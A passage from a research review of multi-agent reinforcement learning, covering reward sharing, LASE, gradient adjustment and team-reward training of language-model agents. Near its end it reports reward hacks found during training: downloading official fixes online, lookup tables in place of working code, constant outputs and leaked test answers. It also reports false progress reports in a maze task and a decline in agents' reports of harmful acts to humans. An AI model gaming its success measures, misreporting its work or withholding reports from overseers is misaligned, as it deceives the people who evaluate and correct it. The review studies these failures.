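An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, drew the more pessimistic conclusion that foresight generally increases the pressure to defect. It reported that a three-step horizon reduced mutual cooperation at λ = 0.3 from 0.782 to 0.597. But the calculation was flawed because it divided each plan's value by the number of steps without making the agent's choices correspondingly less random. The revised version explains that, when the predicted response is the same for every plan, this division only adds noise.

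The size of the earlier effect can be checked with the paper's choice rule. If an agent at λ = 0.3 expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth 0.5 more than defecting, and the agent cooperates 88% of the time. Dividing that advantage by three lowers the agent's cooperation rate to 66%. With a partner that still cooperates 88% of the time, mutual cooperation drops from 0.78 to 0.58, even though the agent has gained no foresight. The earlier result therefore looks almost entirely like noise.

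The revised paper also compares different payoffs using a simpler, fixed model of the partner. The figures for the standard payoffs are almost the same as in the February version, so this comparison probably has the same weakness. A separate comparison using the learned model supports a narrower effect. At λ = 0.3, a longer horizon reduced cooperation under the standard payoffs and when defecting was more tempting, but increased it slightly when defecting was less tempting. At λ = 0.5 and 0.7, a longer horizon made no visible difference.

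None of these experiments deliberately gave the agent a wrong model, so they do not measure how planning increases the damage from an error. If an agent facing tit-for-tat believed that its partner would always cooperate, it would use the right-hand column of the table and defect twice. It would expect a total of 7 but earn 4.5, while the best plan would have earned 6.5. A direct test would give planners the wrong model for each partner, prevent them from correcting it, and compare the losses at different planning horizons.

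### Accurate predictions did not prevent exploitation

An agent can also do badly with an almost perfect model of its partner. Albarracin and colleagues had an agent with λ = 0.6 and a one-step horizon play 100 rounds against a partner that always defected. The agent earned 0.00 per round and its partner 5.00, even though the agent's predictions had a Brier score of 0.001. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect.

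The agent was following its objective, because cooperating is the better reply to a defector at any λ above 0.2. A more accurate prediction only strengthens the case for cooperating under that reward. The agent cooperated in 97% to 100% of rounds with every fixed strategy in this test, but both sides did well only when the partner played tit-for-tat, at 2.98 each.

An otherwise similar but purely selfish agent (λ = 0) exploited it in the same way, earning about 4.9 more per round. Letting selfish agents learn about their partners did not make them cooperate with each other either. A good partner model improves an agent's predictions, but λ determines how the agent uses them.

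### Limiting the damage from a wrong estimate

A shorter horizon lowers the worst-case loss but leaves out later consequences. At γ = 0.99, planning ten steps ahead instead of indefinitely cuts the worst-case loss from 200wε to 19wε, but those ten steps carry only about 10% of the total weight that the discount factor gives to the future. In Harvest, an agent with a short horizon could miss most of the harm from taking the last apple in a patch. The prisoner's dilemma experiments don't support a general rule about horizon length, because a one-step horizon improved cooperation between similar agents at λ = 0.3 but halved it with tit-for-tat.

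The maximum loss is also proportional to w, so a designer could reduce the weight where an estimate is uncertain. Mohamed and colleagues do this in a simple way by keeping the weight at zero until the reward model has had time to learn. Albarracin and colleagues apply a similar idea to the partner model. When the candidate descriptions disagree, the agent relies more on a simpler prediction based on the partner's payoffs:

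prediction = r × learned prediction + (1 − r) × simple prediction

r is higher when the descriptions agree. This helps when uncertainty makes the descriptions disagree, but they can all agree and still be wrong if none of them fits the partner. The formula also leaves λ unchanged. The paper compares results with and without the whole learned model, so it does not show what the adjustment contributes.

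Neither set of experiments varies the social weight with the uncertainty of each estimate. The results at different values of λ suggest that if an agent lowered λ from 0.5 to 0.3 because it was unsure about its partner, cooperation would fall much more than it did with longer horizons in the same experiment. Albarracin and colleagues suggest lowering λ when a partner turns out to be selfish, to prevent exploitation, but they do not test this in the paper.

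Replanning after every step helps because the agent can replace its predictions with what actually happened. It also explains why the two-step planner kept cooperating with tit-for-tat. Its best plan was always to cooperate now and defect in the next round, but when the next round came, it made a new plan that also started with cooperation. Had it carried out each plan in full, it would have defected every other round, and both players would have averaged 2.5 instead of 3. The 2.5 average is calculated from the payoffs, since all of Albarracin and colleagues' planners replanned every round.

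If a partner's rewards stay hidden, an agent may never correct a wrong estimate of them, even though it can correct a wrong prediction of the partner's actions by seeing what the partner does next. An agent that assumes its partner values apples as much as it does can watch the partner eat a hundred of them without learning that each was worth only half as much, and it will repeat the mistake if it replans with the same estimate.

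## Calculating the balance between own and group reward

Even with a better estimate of a partner's payoff, an agent still needs to know how much weight to give it. In most of the cases so far, designers chose that weight by trial and error or set a schedule by hand. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) introduces a small task in which neither own reward nor collective reward is enough by itself.

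### One key for two doors

Two agents move around a four-by-four grid, and each sees only the nine squares around it. Each agent has its own locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its door. Once both doors are open, each agent gets another 1.0 and the episode ends. Otherwise it ends after 150 steps.

Both agents can therefore earn 1.5, but only if the first one to use the key drops it for the other. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other agent has already used it and left it behind. Malenfant and Richards call this kind of unseen help a hidden gift.

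An agent gains nothing by keeping the key after opening its door, so the agents' incentives do not conflict. The difficulty is credit assignment, because the reward for dropping the key comes much later, and only if the other agent has learned to use it.

Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine learning methods, including the value-decomposition method of Sunehag and colleagues. With every method, they opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. Giving each agent a record of its own last action helped only with the plain policy gradient, which makes an agent repeat actions that led to high reward.

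Malenfant and Richards then removed one part of the reward at a time, using these more successful agents. They plot the success rates but don't give the numbers.

| Reward | Success at opening both doors |
|---|---|
| Own and collective | Far above random |
| Own only | None |
| Collective only | Much lower than with both |

When each agent received only its own reward, whichever reached the key first opened its door, and neither had a reason to leave the key for the other. Agents that received only the collective reward got no immediate feedback that opening their own door was progress.

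Changing the rewards by hand gave mixed results. A bonus of 1 for dropping the key after use made the agents learn faster, but a penalty for every step an agent kept the key after opening its door made them avoid the key altogether.

Malenfant and Richards also derived an extra term for the learning update, computed from the collective part of the reward. The term made success more consistent across runs, but computing it requires identifying which part of the learner's reward is collective. When they reversed the term's sign, the agents competed for the key.

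### How much reward agents have to exchange

In a social dilemma, the weight on the group also has to overcome a conflict of incentives. Willis and colleagues calculate how much weight that takes. In their scheme, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

reward after exchange = s × own reward + (1−s)/(n−1) × sum of the others' rewards

The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share s of its own reward that each agent can keep while still doing better by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the others do. At s = 1/n, all agents receive the team average. In a social dilemma, as defined for this measure, cooperation always raises the group's total, so this much sharing is always enough. A level close to 1 means that agents need to share only a little.

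As the earlier comparison of formulas showed, the threshold is 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so each agent has to give slightly more than 40% of its reward to the other. At exactly 40%, two cooperating agents give each other 1.2, and the transfers cancel out. An agent that defects against a cooperator gives away 2 of its 5 and keeps 3, the same as it would have received by cooperating.

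### Estimating the level by training

A Markov game has far too many possible strategies to compare in this way. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis and colleagues therefore estimate the level by training agents:

1. They train one agent alone, then add the others one at a time. Every agent learns from its own reward only.
2. They continue training the full group while lowering s in nine stages. At the start, an agent values its own reward 20 times as much as the same reward to another agent. By the end, it values them equally.
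3. They compare the collective returns and choose the largest s whose return is not significantly worse than the best one.

The agents start out selfish by design. If a group can leave a selfish equilibrium at a given s, that equilibrium is probably no longer stable. Agents that start out cooperative might simply stay cooperative, whether or not the selfish equilibrium is stable.

Willis and colleagues tested the procedure on three games from Melting Pot, a suite for evaluating multi-agent learning. Two of them, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, are versions of Harvest and Cleanup.

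| Game | Agents | Estimated self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | At least 0.29, below 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 7 | At least 0.25, below 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None, because the game is not a social dilemma |

In Commons Harvest, the average collective return rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. Without exchange, groups of two to four agents harvested sustainably, but the harvest collapsed in groups of five or more. Each agent keeps the whole benefit of an extra apple, while its share of the later loss shrinks as the group grows.

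In one recorded Clean Up group, three selfish agents cleaned the river until apples appeared and then left to pick them. After training with reward exchange, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples. At s = 0.25, an agent keeps a quarter of its own reward and gets an eighth of each other agent's. If the other six agents pick 700 apples each, the cleaner receives 525 and each picker receives 612.5. Without exchange, the cleaner would receive 0 and each picker 700.

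These estimates are less certain than the narrow ranges suggest, because each setting had only five runs and Willis and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.1. In Clean Up, the p-value for s = 0.29 was 0.06, so the more common threshold of 0.05 would have given the same estimate as for Commons Harvest.

The method also measures cooperation against the best result the agents learned, which may be well below the best possible. In Commons Harvest, a single agent on its own collected more than seven agents did together. With rewards averaged across the team, every agent would have been better off if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested.

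Willis and colleagues tested the levels by training new groups of agents that had already learned to play alone. Groups at s* performed best in both games, ahead of groups trained on the team average, perhaps because a stronger own reward made credit assignment easier. Groups with an s slightly above the estimated range also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The self-interest level is therefore a cautious choice, and agents that do not start out selfish may need less exchange.

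### When exchange solves the wrong problem

In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all agents, so with five agents, each gets 0.4. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total, even though the game looks like a social dilemma.

Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Even a selfish agent therefore does better in the long run by eating green ones, because it benefits when the others eat the new green ones.

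Agents that started training in a group of five did not discover this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that started alone learned it, because a single agent receives the full reward of 2 from a green mushroom. A designer who saw only the first group might have blamed selfishness and added a social term, even though the agents' own rewards already favoured the better behaviour.

### Separate estimates of own and social value

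When an agent trains on a mixture of own and group reward, it has to solve the conflict of incentives and the credit assignment problem with a single number. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, proposed keeping the two apart. In their method, BAROCCO, each agent learns one estimate of its own future reward and another of its contribution to the group's. It combines them only when it chooses or reinforces an action:

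combined value = (1−λ) × own value + λ × social value

The social estimate can then use methods designed for credit assignment in teams. The designer still chooses λ in advance, and too high a value can be harmful. Ivanov and colleagues show this in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 10, but one player can also "sacrifice", taking 0 so that the other gets 21. Both agents cooperated at λ from 0.4 to 0.8, and from 0.9 upwards one sacrificed itself. (From the payoffs alone, these changes should come at about 0.5 and 0.91.)

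In Harvest, BAROCCO agents picked over 800 apples per episode, compared with about 200 for selfish agents. But agents trained on the group's summed reward, without a separate estimate, picked even more, so BAROCCO's theoretically better credit assignment did not make up for its extra complexity in this game.

### Adjusting the gradient instead of the reward

Li and colleagues combine own and group interests in the learning update itself. An agent's loss is its reward with the sign reversed, and the gradient measures how a small change in each parameter of the agent's network affects that loss. The agent learns by moving the parameters against the gradient to reduce the loss.

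Their method, Altruistic Gradient Adjustment, replaces the usual gradient with

g_group + λ × (g_own + H × g_group)

where g_group contains the gradients of the group's loss with respect to each agent's parameters, and g_own contains the gradients of the agents' own losses. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the group's loss, which describe how g_group changes as the parameters change. Moving against H × g_group leads towards a point where the group's gradient is zero.

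The designer chooses the size of λ, and the method sets its sign during training from the three gradient terms. Li and colleagues prove that, with the right sign, the adjustment pulls the update towards a nearby minimum of the group's loss and pushes it away from a nearby maximum. "Pulls towards" means that the update points at least as closely in the direction of H × g_group as the unadjusted group gradient does.

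The proof assumes that all losses are twice differentiable and that the parameters are already near a point where the group's gradient is zero. It does not show that training will bring the parameters near such a point, or that the minimum of the loss it finds is the best one. It also does not guarantee any agent a lowest level of reward.

A small example shows how little protection an agent's own gradient may give it. Suppose a single number w describes an agent's behaviour. The group's loss is w²/2, so the group does best at w = 0. The agent's own loss is −w, so it does better the higher w is. The adjusted gradient is then

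w + λ × (w − 1)

When w is between 0 and 1, the sign rule makes λ negative, so training moves w towards 0, the group's best point, whether the magnitude of λ is 0.1 or 100. If λ stayed positive, training would settle at w = 0.09 for λ = 0.1, a small shift in the agent's favour, and at w = 0.99 for λ = 100. The agent's own gradient changes the size of the steps but not the target. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they focus mainly on the group's objective.

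The game used to test the method gives each of two players a budget of 1, multiplies their contributions by 1.5 and splits the result equally. Each unit a player contributes lowers that player's payoff by 0.25 and raises the other's by 0.75, so the game's self-interest level is 0.75. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Training | Total reward (maximum 3) | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 2.32 | 0.923 |
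| Summed reward | 2.81 | 0.941 |
| Adjusted gradient | 2.90 | 0.960 |

In Cleanup with five agents, the adjusted gradient gave a collective return of 105, about 56% above the next-best method. It also did best in Harvest. These comparisons used only three runs. The group objective in both games included a term for equal rewards as well as the agents' summed rewards, so part of the advantage may come from the objective rather than the adjustment.

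Li and colleagues also built a StarCraft battle in which each of ten units earns reward for the damage it causes and loses reward if it dies. Groups trained with the adjusted gradient won 92.64% of their battles, the highest rate among the methods compared. A λ of 100 worked best overall in all three of these larger games, but Li and colleagues had to find that value by trial.

The extra calculation makes each learning step slower. In the two-player game, a step took 2.7 times as long as with own reward. But the method needed 1,389 steps instead of 4,272, so its total running time was slightly shorter, at 1,035 milliseconds instead of 1,166. Training on the summed reward was faster than both, at 910 milliseconds.

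### LASE: giving more to partners that help

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LASE, which adjusts the balance separately for each partner while the agents play. At every step, each agent gives part of its reward to the others, based on how much they seem to have helped it. The gifts come out of the giver's own reward, so the group's total stays the same.

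To set the gift for a partner, an agent goes through four steps:

1. It estimates its own future reward, given the actions that all agents have just taken.
2. It estimates what the partner can see and predicts how likely the partner was to take each possible action.
3. It calculates the future reward it would have expected on average over those actions, with everyone else's actions unchanged.
4. It gives more if the partner's actual action was better for it than this average.

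The share of its reward that it gives is

(value with the actual action − expected value) ÷ ((N−1) × (best value − worst value))

where N is the number of agents, and the best and worst values are taken over the partner's possible actions. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing.

Suppose an agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and expects its partner to cooperate with probability 0.6. It expects to earn 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If the partner cooperates, the agent earns 3 and gives away (3 − 1.8)/3, or 40%, of that reward. If the partner defects, the agent gives nothing.

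The size of the gift therefore depends on how surprising the cooperation is. An agent that expects cooperation with probability 0.9 gives only 10%, and one that is certain of it gives nothing. As partners become more reliable, the gifts shrink and the original temptation to defect returns.

Kong and colleagues derive a learning rule for such games, assuming that both agents predict each other accurately. If both cooperate with probability θ, the advantage of cooperating under this rule is 4 − 6θ in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation should therefore settle at about 67%, whereas a fixed exchange with s just below 0.6 makes full cooperation the best choice. For the milder payoffs that Kong and colleagues used, the rule gives about 83%, but their trained agents reached about 93%.

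### LASE with cleaners and free riders

Kong and colleagues also tested LASE in four grid games, with five runs each. LASE agents had higher collective returns than selfish agents and agents with inequity penalties or influence rewards. Agents trained on the group's total reward had higher returns than LASE agents in three of the four games, including Cleanup.

The exception was a hunting game in which agents leave after their first catch and so miss any later group reward. Agents trained on the total reward often waited until the last few steps and missed the chance to hunt together.

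Reward equality in Cleanup was 0.80 with LASE and 0.50 with training on the group total. In the run that Kong and colleagues show in detail, one of four agents did all the cleaning and picked no apples, but it received the largest gifts. Without gifts, equality in such a group could be at most 0.75.

Kong and colleagues tested whether LASE protects an agent from exploitation by placing a LASE agent in Cleanup with three scripted partners. One always cleaned, another always went for apples and the third acted at random. The LASE agent gave a larger share of its reward to the cleaner than to the apple picker.

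In another test, a LASE agent played with three selfish learners. Its gifts led one of them to clean while the LASE agent picked apples. When an agent trained on the group's total reward replaced the LASE agent, the new agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing itself. The group's total reward was similar in both cases.

These tests do not rule out partners that exploit the gift formula itself. If a partner cooperates at random with probability p, and the LASE agent knows p, the partner's average share is at most p × (1−p). That limit is 25% for a partner that cooperates half the time and 9% for one that cooperates 90% of the time. The agent would give nothing to a partner whose cleaning it predicted perfectly, so the larger gifts to the scripted cleaner depended on imperfect predictions.

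### Information, consent and new partners

| Method | What it must know | Whose agreement it needs | Cost in larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward exchange | Everyone's rewards | All agents, once in advance | Cheap to run, but estimating s* takes more training |
| Gradient adjustment | Own and group losses, and the group's gradients for all agents | Everyone whose agent joins the shared training | Grows with the total number of parameters |
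| LASE | Everyone's actions and the agent's own rewards | The giver only | Grows with the number of pairs of agents |
| BAROCCO | Everyone's rewards, plus shared information during training | Everyone whose agent joins the shared training | Depends on the credit assignment method |

Estimating the self-interest level takes a lot of training. Each stage takes 18 million steps, so a run that adds seven agents one by one and then tests nine values of s takes 288 million steps. LASE doesn't need this search, but each agent has to evaluate every action that each partner could have taken. With seven possible actions in Cleanup, a group of four makes 84 evaluations per step and a group of eight makes 392. Kong and colleagues report that LASE still worked with eight agents in two of their games.

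Consent matters most for reward exchange, because the exchange has to be binding. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits so that each has less reason to overfish. A nation that stayed out would keep all its profits and still benefit from the others' restraint. LASE does not need a general agreement, but its agents cannot refuse a gift. Kong and colleagues leave open what would happen if agents could refuse.

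A partner outside a reward-exchange agreement can exploit agents that have learned to cooperate under it. Willis and colleagues mixed cooperative and selfish agents in Commons Harvest and compared each agent's own reward. An agent earned more by harvesting selfishly, no matter how many of the others cooperated.

Gradient adjustment has the same weakness, because it shapes agents while they learn and gives them no way to respond to a selfish newcomer after training ends. In the two-player contribution game, an agent that has learned to contribute its whole budget earns 0.75 against a partner that contributes nothing, while the partner earns 1.75. If both contributed everything, each would earn 1.5.

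LASE can reduce its gifts when a partner stops helping, but only if it knows what the partner did. In the hidden gifts task, an agent usually cannot see the other drop the key, so it would not know that it had received any help to reward.

None of the three main papers compares its method with those of the other two, and their results in Cleanup are not comparable. Willis and colleagues used seven agents and episodes of 2,000 steps, Li and colleagues used five agents, and Kong and colleagues used four agents and episodes of 100 steps. Kong and colleagues also removed the cleaning beam, so their agents had to walk to each piece of waste.

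## Language-model teams trained on one team reward

Reward exchange, LASE and gradient adjustment are ways to balance agents' separate rewards. Two projects avoid this problem by giving every agent in a language-model team the same reward. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trained groups of identical agents that decide for themselves when to send messages. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model to run an organisation with a chief agent and hired specialists. Neither project estimates what each agent contributed, although in earlier experiments a plain team reward slowed learning and produced lazy agents.

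### Four copies of one model

An s³ team is several copies of one language model (four during training) with no leader, assigned roles or speaking order. The agents work in parallel on separate copies of the task and cannot read one another's reasoning. Each agent can message one teammate or all of them, and chooses when to read its own messages.

Every agent gets the reward

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × tokens the team generated ÷ the team's token allowance)

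where S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 if none does. A token is a word or part of a word, and each agent can generate about 8,000 of them. A successful team that spends half its allowance receives 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and one that spends all of it receives 0.75.

Jha and colleagues reward the team's best result because a sum would give larger teams more reward for the same success. If every agent submitted a correct answer, a team of four would earn 4 and a team of eight would earn 8 for solving the same problem. An average would reward each agent for its own correct answer, which they expect would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus. When only the best result counts, three agents in a team of four can earn the full reward by helping the fourth solve the problem.

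The s³ reward penalizes token use only when a team succeeds, because penalizing failed teams too would encourage a struggling team to give up. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of success if it uses its whole token allowance. Trying earns 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 on average, and giving up earns 0. If failed teams also lost 0.25, trying would earn 0.075 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15 on average, and the team would do better to stop at once.

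In *s³*, messages earn no reward of their own. Jha and colleagues don't argue for this separately, but they note that redundant messages already use up tokens. Another possible reason is that agents could earn the earlier rewards for creating subagents and for influencing other players without doing better at the task. Natasha Jaques, who proposed the influence reward in 2018, is one of two senior authors on *s³*, in which agents gain from influencing a teammate only if the team succeeds.

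### Comparing eight attempts at the same problem

During training, eight separate teams attempt each problem. Each team's reward is then compared with the others' to give its team-relative advantage:

advantage = (team's reward − average reward of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

Every token that a team's members generate gets the same advantage, whether it is part of a message, a move or private reasoning. Training makes these tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

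Suppose six teams succeed with a reward of 0.875 each and two fail with a reward of 0. The average is 0.656 and the standard deviation is 0.379, so each successful team gets an advantage of 0.58 and each failed team gets −1.73. An agent that did nothing in a successful team also gets 0.58. But if one agent sits idle in all eight teams, its advantages add up to zero, and training neither encourages nor discourages idleness. If idle agents are more common in the failed teams, training discourages it. Over many attempts, training can therefore reinforce useful behaviour, even though an individual agent's advantage often doesn't reflect what that agent contributed.

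A group of eight teams provides no training signal when all of them fail. Early in training on the first of the two tasks below, about 3% of teams succeeded. If all problems were equally hard, 78% of groups would have contained no successful team.

When all eight teams succeed, their rewards differ only because of token use, so a small token penalty can have a large effect on learning. If four teams receive 0.875 and four receive 0.865, the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if half the teams had failed.

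Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the signal gets noisier in larger teams, as the global reward did in the bar problem.

### Sorting numbers and searching a maze

In the first task, each of the four agents receives a private number between 1 and 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four in ascending order, which no agent can do without the others' numbers. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, is small enough that even passing on a number reliably is hard for it.

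In the second task, the agents search a branching maze of 391 rooms for an exit in one of 27 terminal rooms. Any agent could find it alone, but a full search can take 780 moves, which usually exceeds a single agent's token limit. Jha and colleagues used the larger Qwen3-1.7B and first fine-tuned it on scripted demonstrations in which explorers announced the branch they were taking and reported the branches they had finished.

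The table gives success rates for teams of four on problems held back from training.

| Training | Sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, with messages | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Imitating successful teams | 34.9% | Not tested |
| Team reward, without messages | Impossible | 70.3% |
| Agents trained alone, best of four | Impossible | 80.2% |

The baselines had matched budgets. In the maze, for example, the agents trained alone saw the same problems as the team, generated as many individual attempts per update and had the same token allowance. At test time, four of them searched independently, and Jha and colleagues counted a success if any of them found the exit.

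The sorting result is the stronger one. Success rose from 1.6% to 93.2% without demonstrations, although the prompt did include an example of a message to all teammates. At first, about half the teams had an agent that never sent its number. By the end, each agent sent exactly one message to everyone in about 80% of teams.

This habit also worked in some teams larger than those used in training. With eight agents, s³ succeeded more than twenty times as often as the model trained by imitation, but every method performed poorly with sixteen. If each number has a 95% chance of reaching a given agent correctly, that agent has an 86% chance of collecting all the others' numbers correctly in a team of four and a 46% chance in a team of sixteen.

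The maze result is weaker. The 9.4-point lead over four independent agents was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the 7.3-point lead with six agents was significant. With eight or more agents, independent agents found the exit so often that communication gave no clear advantage.

Most of the success in the maze also came from the demonstrations. After the demonstrations but before any reinforcement learning, communicating teams succeeded 84.9% of the time, and training on the team reward added only 4.7 points. Without demonstrations, teams trained on the same reward succeeded just 13.5% of the time, slightly less often than independent agents trained the same way (15.1%).

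Removing messages lowered performance by 19 points, but this probably overstates their value because the agents in that comparison had started from demonstrations with messages. Agents trained alone, which had learned from demonstrations without messages, did ten points better.

The maze also shows a weakness of giving every action the same credit. Agents sometimes reported a branch as finished when they had seen only part of it. If another agent found the exit anyway, training reinforced the false report along with the successful search. Teams in which an agent read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. Over training, the share of teams in which an agent read any false report of this kind fell only from 12% to 10%.

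### Agents rewarded individually stopped sharing

When the sorting task uses individual rewards, an agent earns a reward only if its own list is correct, so sending its number helps its teammates but not itself. Over training with these rewards, the share of agents that read their messages before sending their own number rose to 48%. With the team reward, it fell from 20% to 0.4%.

Jha and colleagues describe this as a social dilemma, because each agent does best by waiting for the others to share. Late in training, agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent at least one. But teams with a silent agent had a success rate 6.1 percentage points lower than teams without one.

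These figures fit a social dilemma, but they are correlations, and the agents' reasoning does not suggest a deliberate plan to free-ride. Silent agents mentioned reward or credit in 1% of their turns and planned to send their number in 47%. Many were distracted by teammates' messages. Late in training, 54% of agents whose first turn was interrupted by a teammate's message never sent one themselves, compared with 16% of the rest. Agents on the team reward learned to send their number before any message could interrupt them, while agents on individual rewards gained nothing from learning this.

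In the maze, individual rewards worked as well as the team reward. Jha and colleagues expected this because an agent can use its teammates' reports to find the exit itself. However, the search ends when the first agent reaches the exit, and only that agent is rewarded, so a helpful report can also let a teammate get there first. The agents started from demonstrations full of honest reports, and 200 training updates may have been too few for them to learn to withhold information.

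### Avalon-M1: a chief agent and up to eight specialists

Avalon-M1-Mini has 120 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as the model in the maze. A chief agent, called the CEO, reads the task, decides which specialists to hire and writes their role descriptions. All the agents use the same model weights and differ only in the instructions and information they receive. They share files and a message board, and each can read a full record of any teammate's work.

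Kimi K2.5's developers froze its subagents to avoid the credit assignment problem, but Zarov and colleagues trained every agent. They first fine-tuned the model on 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2, then trained it for 200 steps on 147 sets of tasks, from rebuilding software in a different programming language to trading in simulated markets.

The reward is the total the organisation earns from the task, whichever agent earns it. Zarov and colleagues compare 16 attempts at each task and give every token in an organisation the same advantage, much as in s³. For some long-term tasks, such as growing an investment, they use a different formula that makes the agents more cautious.

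Zarov and colleagues subtract penalties from the team reward for malformed or failed tool calls and for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allows. The hiring penalty resembles Kimi K2.5's reward for creating subagents. Because of this penalty, the amount of hiring is poor evidence of what the team would learn from the task reward alone.

A deadline also shapes what the agents learn. Each attempt stops after a set time, which rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five by the end. The organisation keeps whatever it has earned when the attempt stops. It earns more by working in parallel if that gets more done in time, but it earns nothing extra for finishing early.

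### Better scores, mostly from more computation

Over the 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The average covers budgets of zero, two, four and eight specialists, so it includes the CEO working alone. About a fifth of the training attempts also used a single agent. Part of the rise may therefore come from better individual work.

After training, organisations with a budget of eight specialists beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. Zarov and colleagues also tested two other ways to use more computation. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had generated as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked independently, and another copy of the model chose one of their answers.

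| Benchmark | Single agent | Organisation of up to eight specialists | Single agent, same number of tokens | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench, professional work | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| BrowseComp-Internal, research questions | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, computer tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
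| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (Hard), software repairs | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

On the benchmarks where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, giving that agent more tokens recovered about four fifths of the gain. The organisation beat eight independent agents by less than one point on average. Its main advantage was speed, taking about a third as long as a single agent given the same number of tokens and just over half as long as the independent agents. These times are calculated from assumed generation speeds, which removes differences in server load.

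Zarov and colleagues found that organisations of agents brought the largest gains in knowledge work that the agents could divide. Organisations did not help on the coding benchmarks overall, although a team with a budget of two scored 35.3% on the software repairs, compared with 23.5% for a budget of eight. In a betting simulation, the single agent lost about 4% of its money and the eight-specialist organisation lost 23%.

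The organisations changed how they worked during training. On software projects, the share of hires who were lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11%. These leads did most of the building, while other agents tested and reviewed their work. Across all tasks, the share of organisations in which an agent reviewed a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%. The reward did not specify these roles, but lead engineers and code review are common in the text that language models learn from. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that this training text and the built-in CEO may have influenced the result.

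### When the whole team is rewarded for a trick

A shared reward is only as good as the measure of success behind it. An appendix to *Avalon-M1* lists the reward hacks and other faults that Zarov and colleagues found while training. They made 305 fixes across 114 collections of task code. The main kinds of reward hack were:

- Leaked answers. In 60 environments, feedback or error messages revealed part of the reference solution or the hidden tests.
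- Recoverable solutions. Agents could find the official fix in a project's version history. After Zarov and colleagues removed that history from one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.
- Delegated work. One organisation had to write a database server in Rust, but its Rust program simply started a server written in Python.
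- Lookup tables. One agent stored the expected outputs of test programs instead of building a working compiler. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.
- Constant answers. A program that was supposed to run WebAssembly code printed "error" every time and earned 75% of the best honest score.

These hacks are the same kind of failure as the stopped car on the on-ramp. Because the advantage is shared, if one specialist finds the official fix online, training also reinforces the CEO that hired it and the reviewer that approved its work. Individual credit would still reward the specialist for the trick, so only a better measure of success can solve this. Zarov and colleagues often found that blocking one route led agents to another.

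### Agents refused harmful acts but reported fewer of them

Zarov and colleagues tested ten versions of the model, from training step 50 to step 200, in three scenarios that the training had not covered. In one, agents could take control from a human committee. In another, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. The third was modelled on an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack and none alerted a human. They ran each scenario 30 times per version.

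| Scenario | Harmful act | Reports to humans at step 50 | Reports to humans later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | No agent did it | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined in | 77% of runs | 0–3% of runs from step 150 |

Reporting fell and stayed low in two scenarios. In the third, it recovered to 68% by step 190 before falling again, and the overall change was not significant. The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97% or more of the runs up to step 180, and in 70% at step 200.

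Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not isolate the cause. They could do so by training one version of the model with a reward for justified reports and another without it. They would also need to train a single agent on the same tasks to see whether the team reward matters. They cite other research in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or offered alternatives to reporting.

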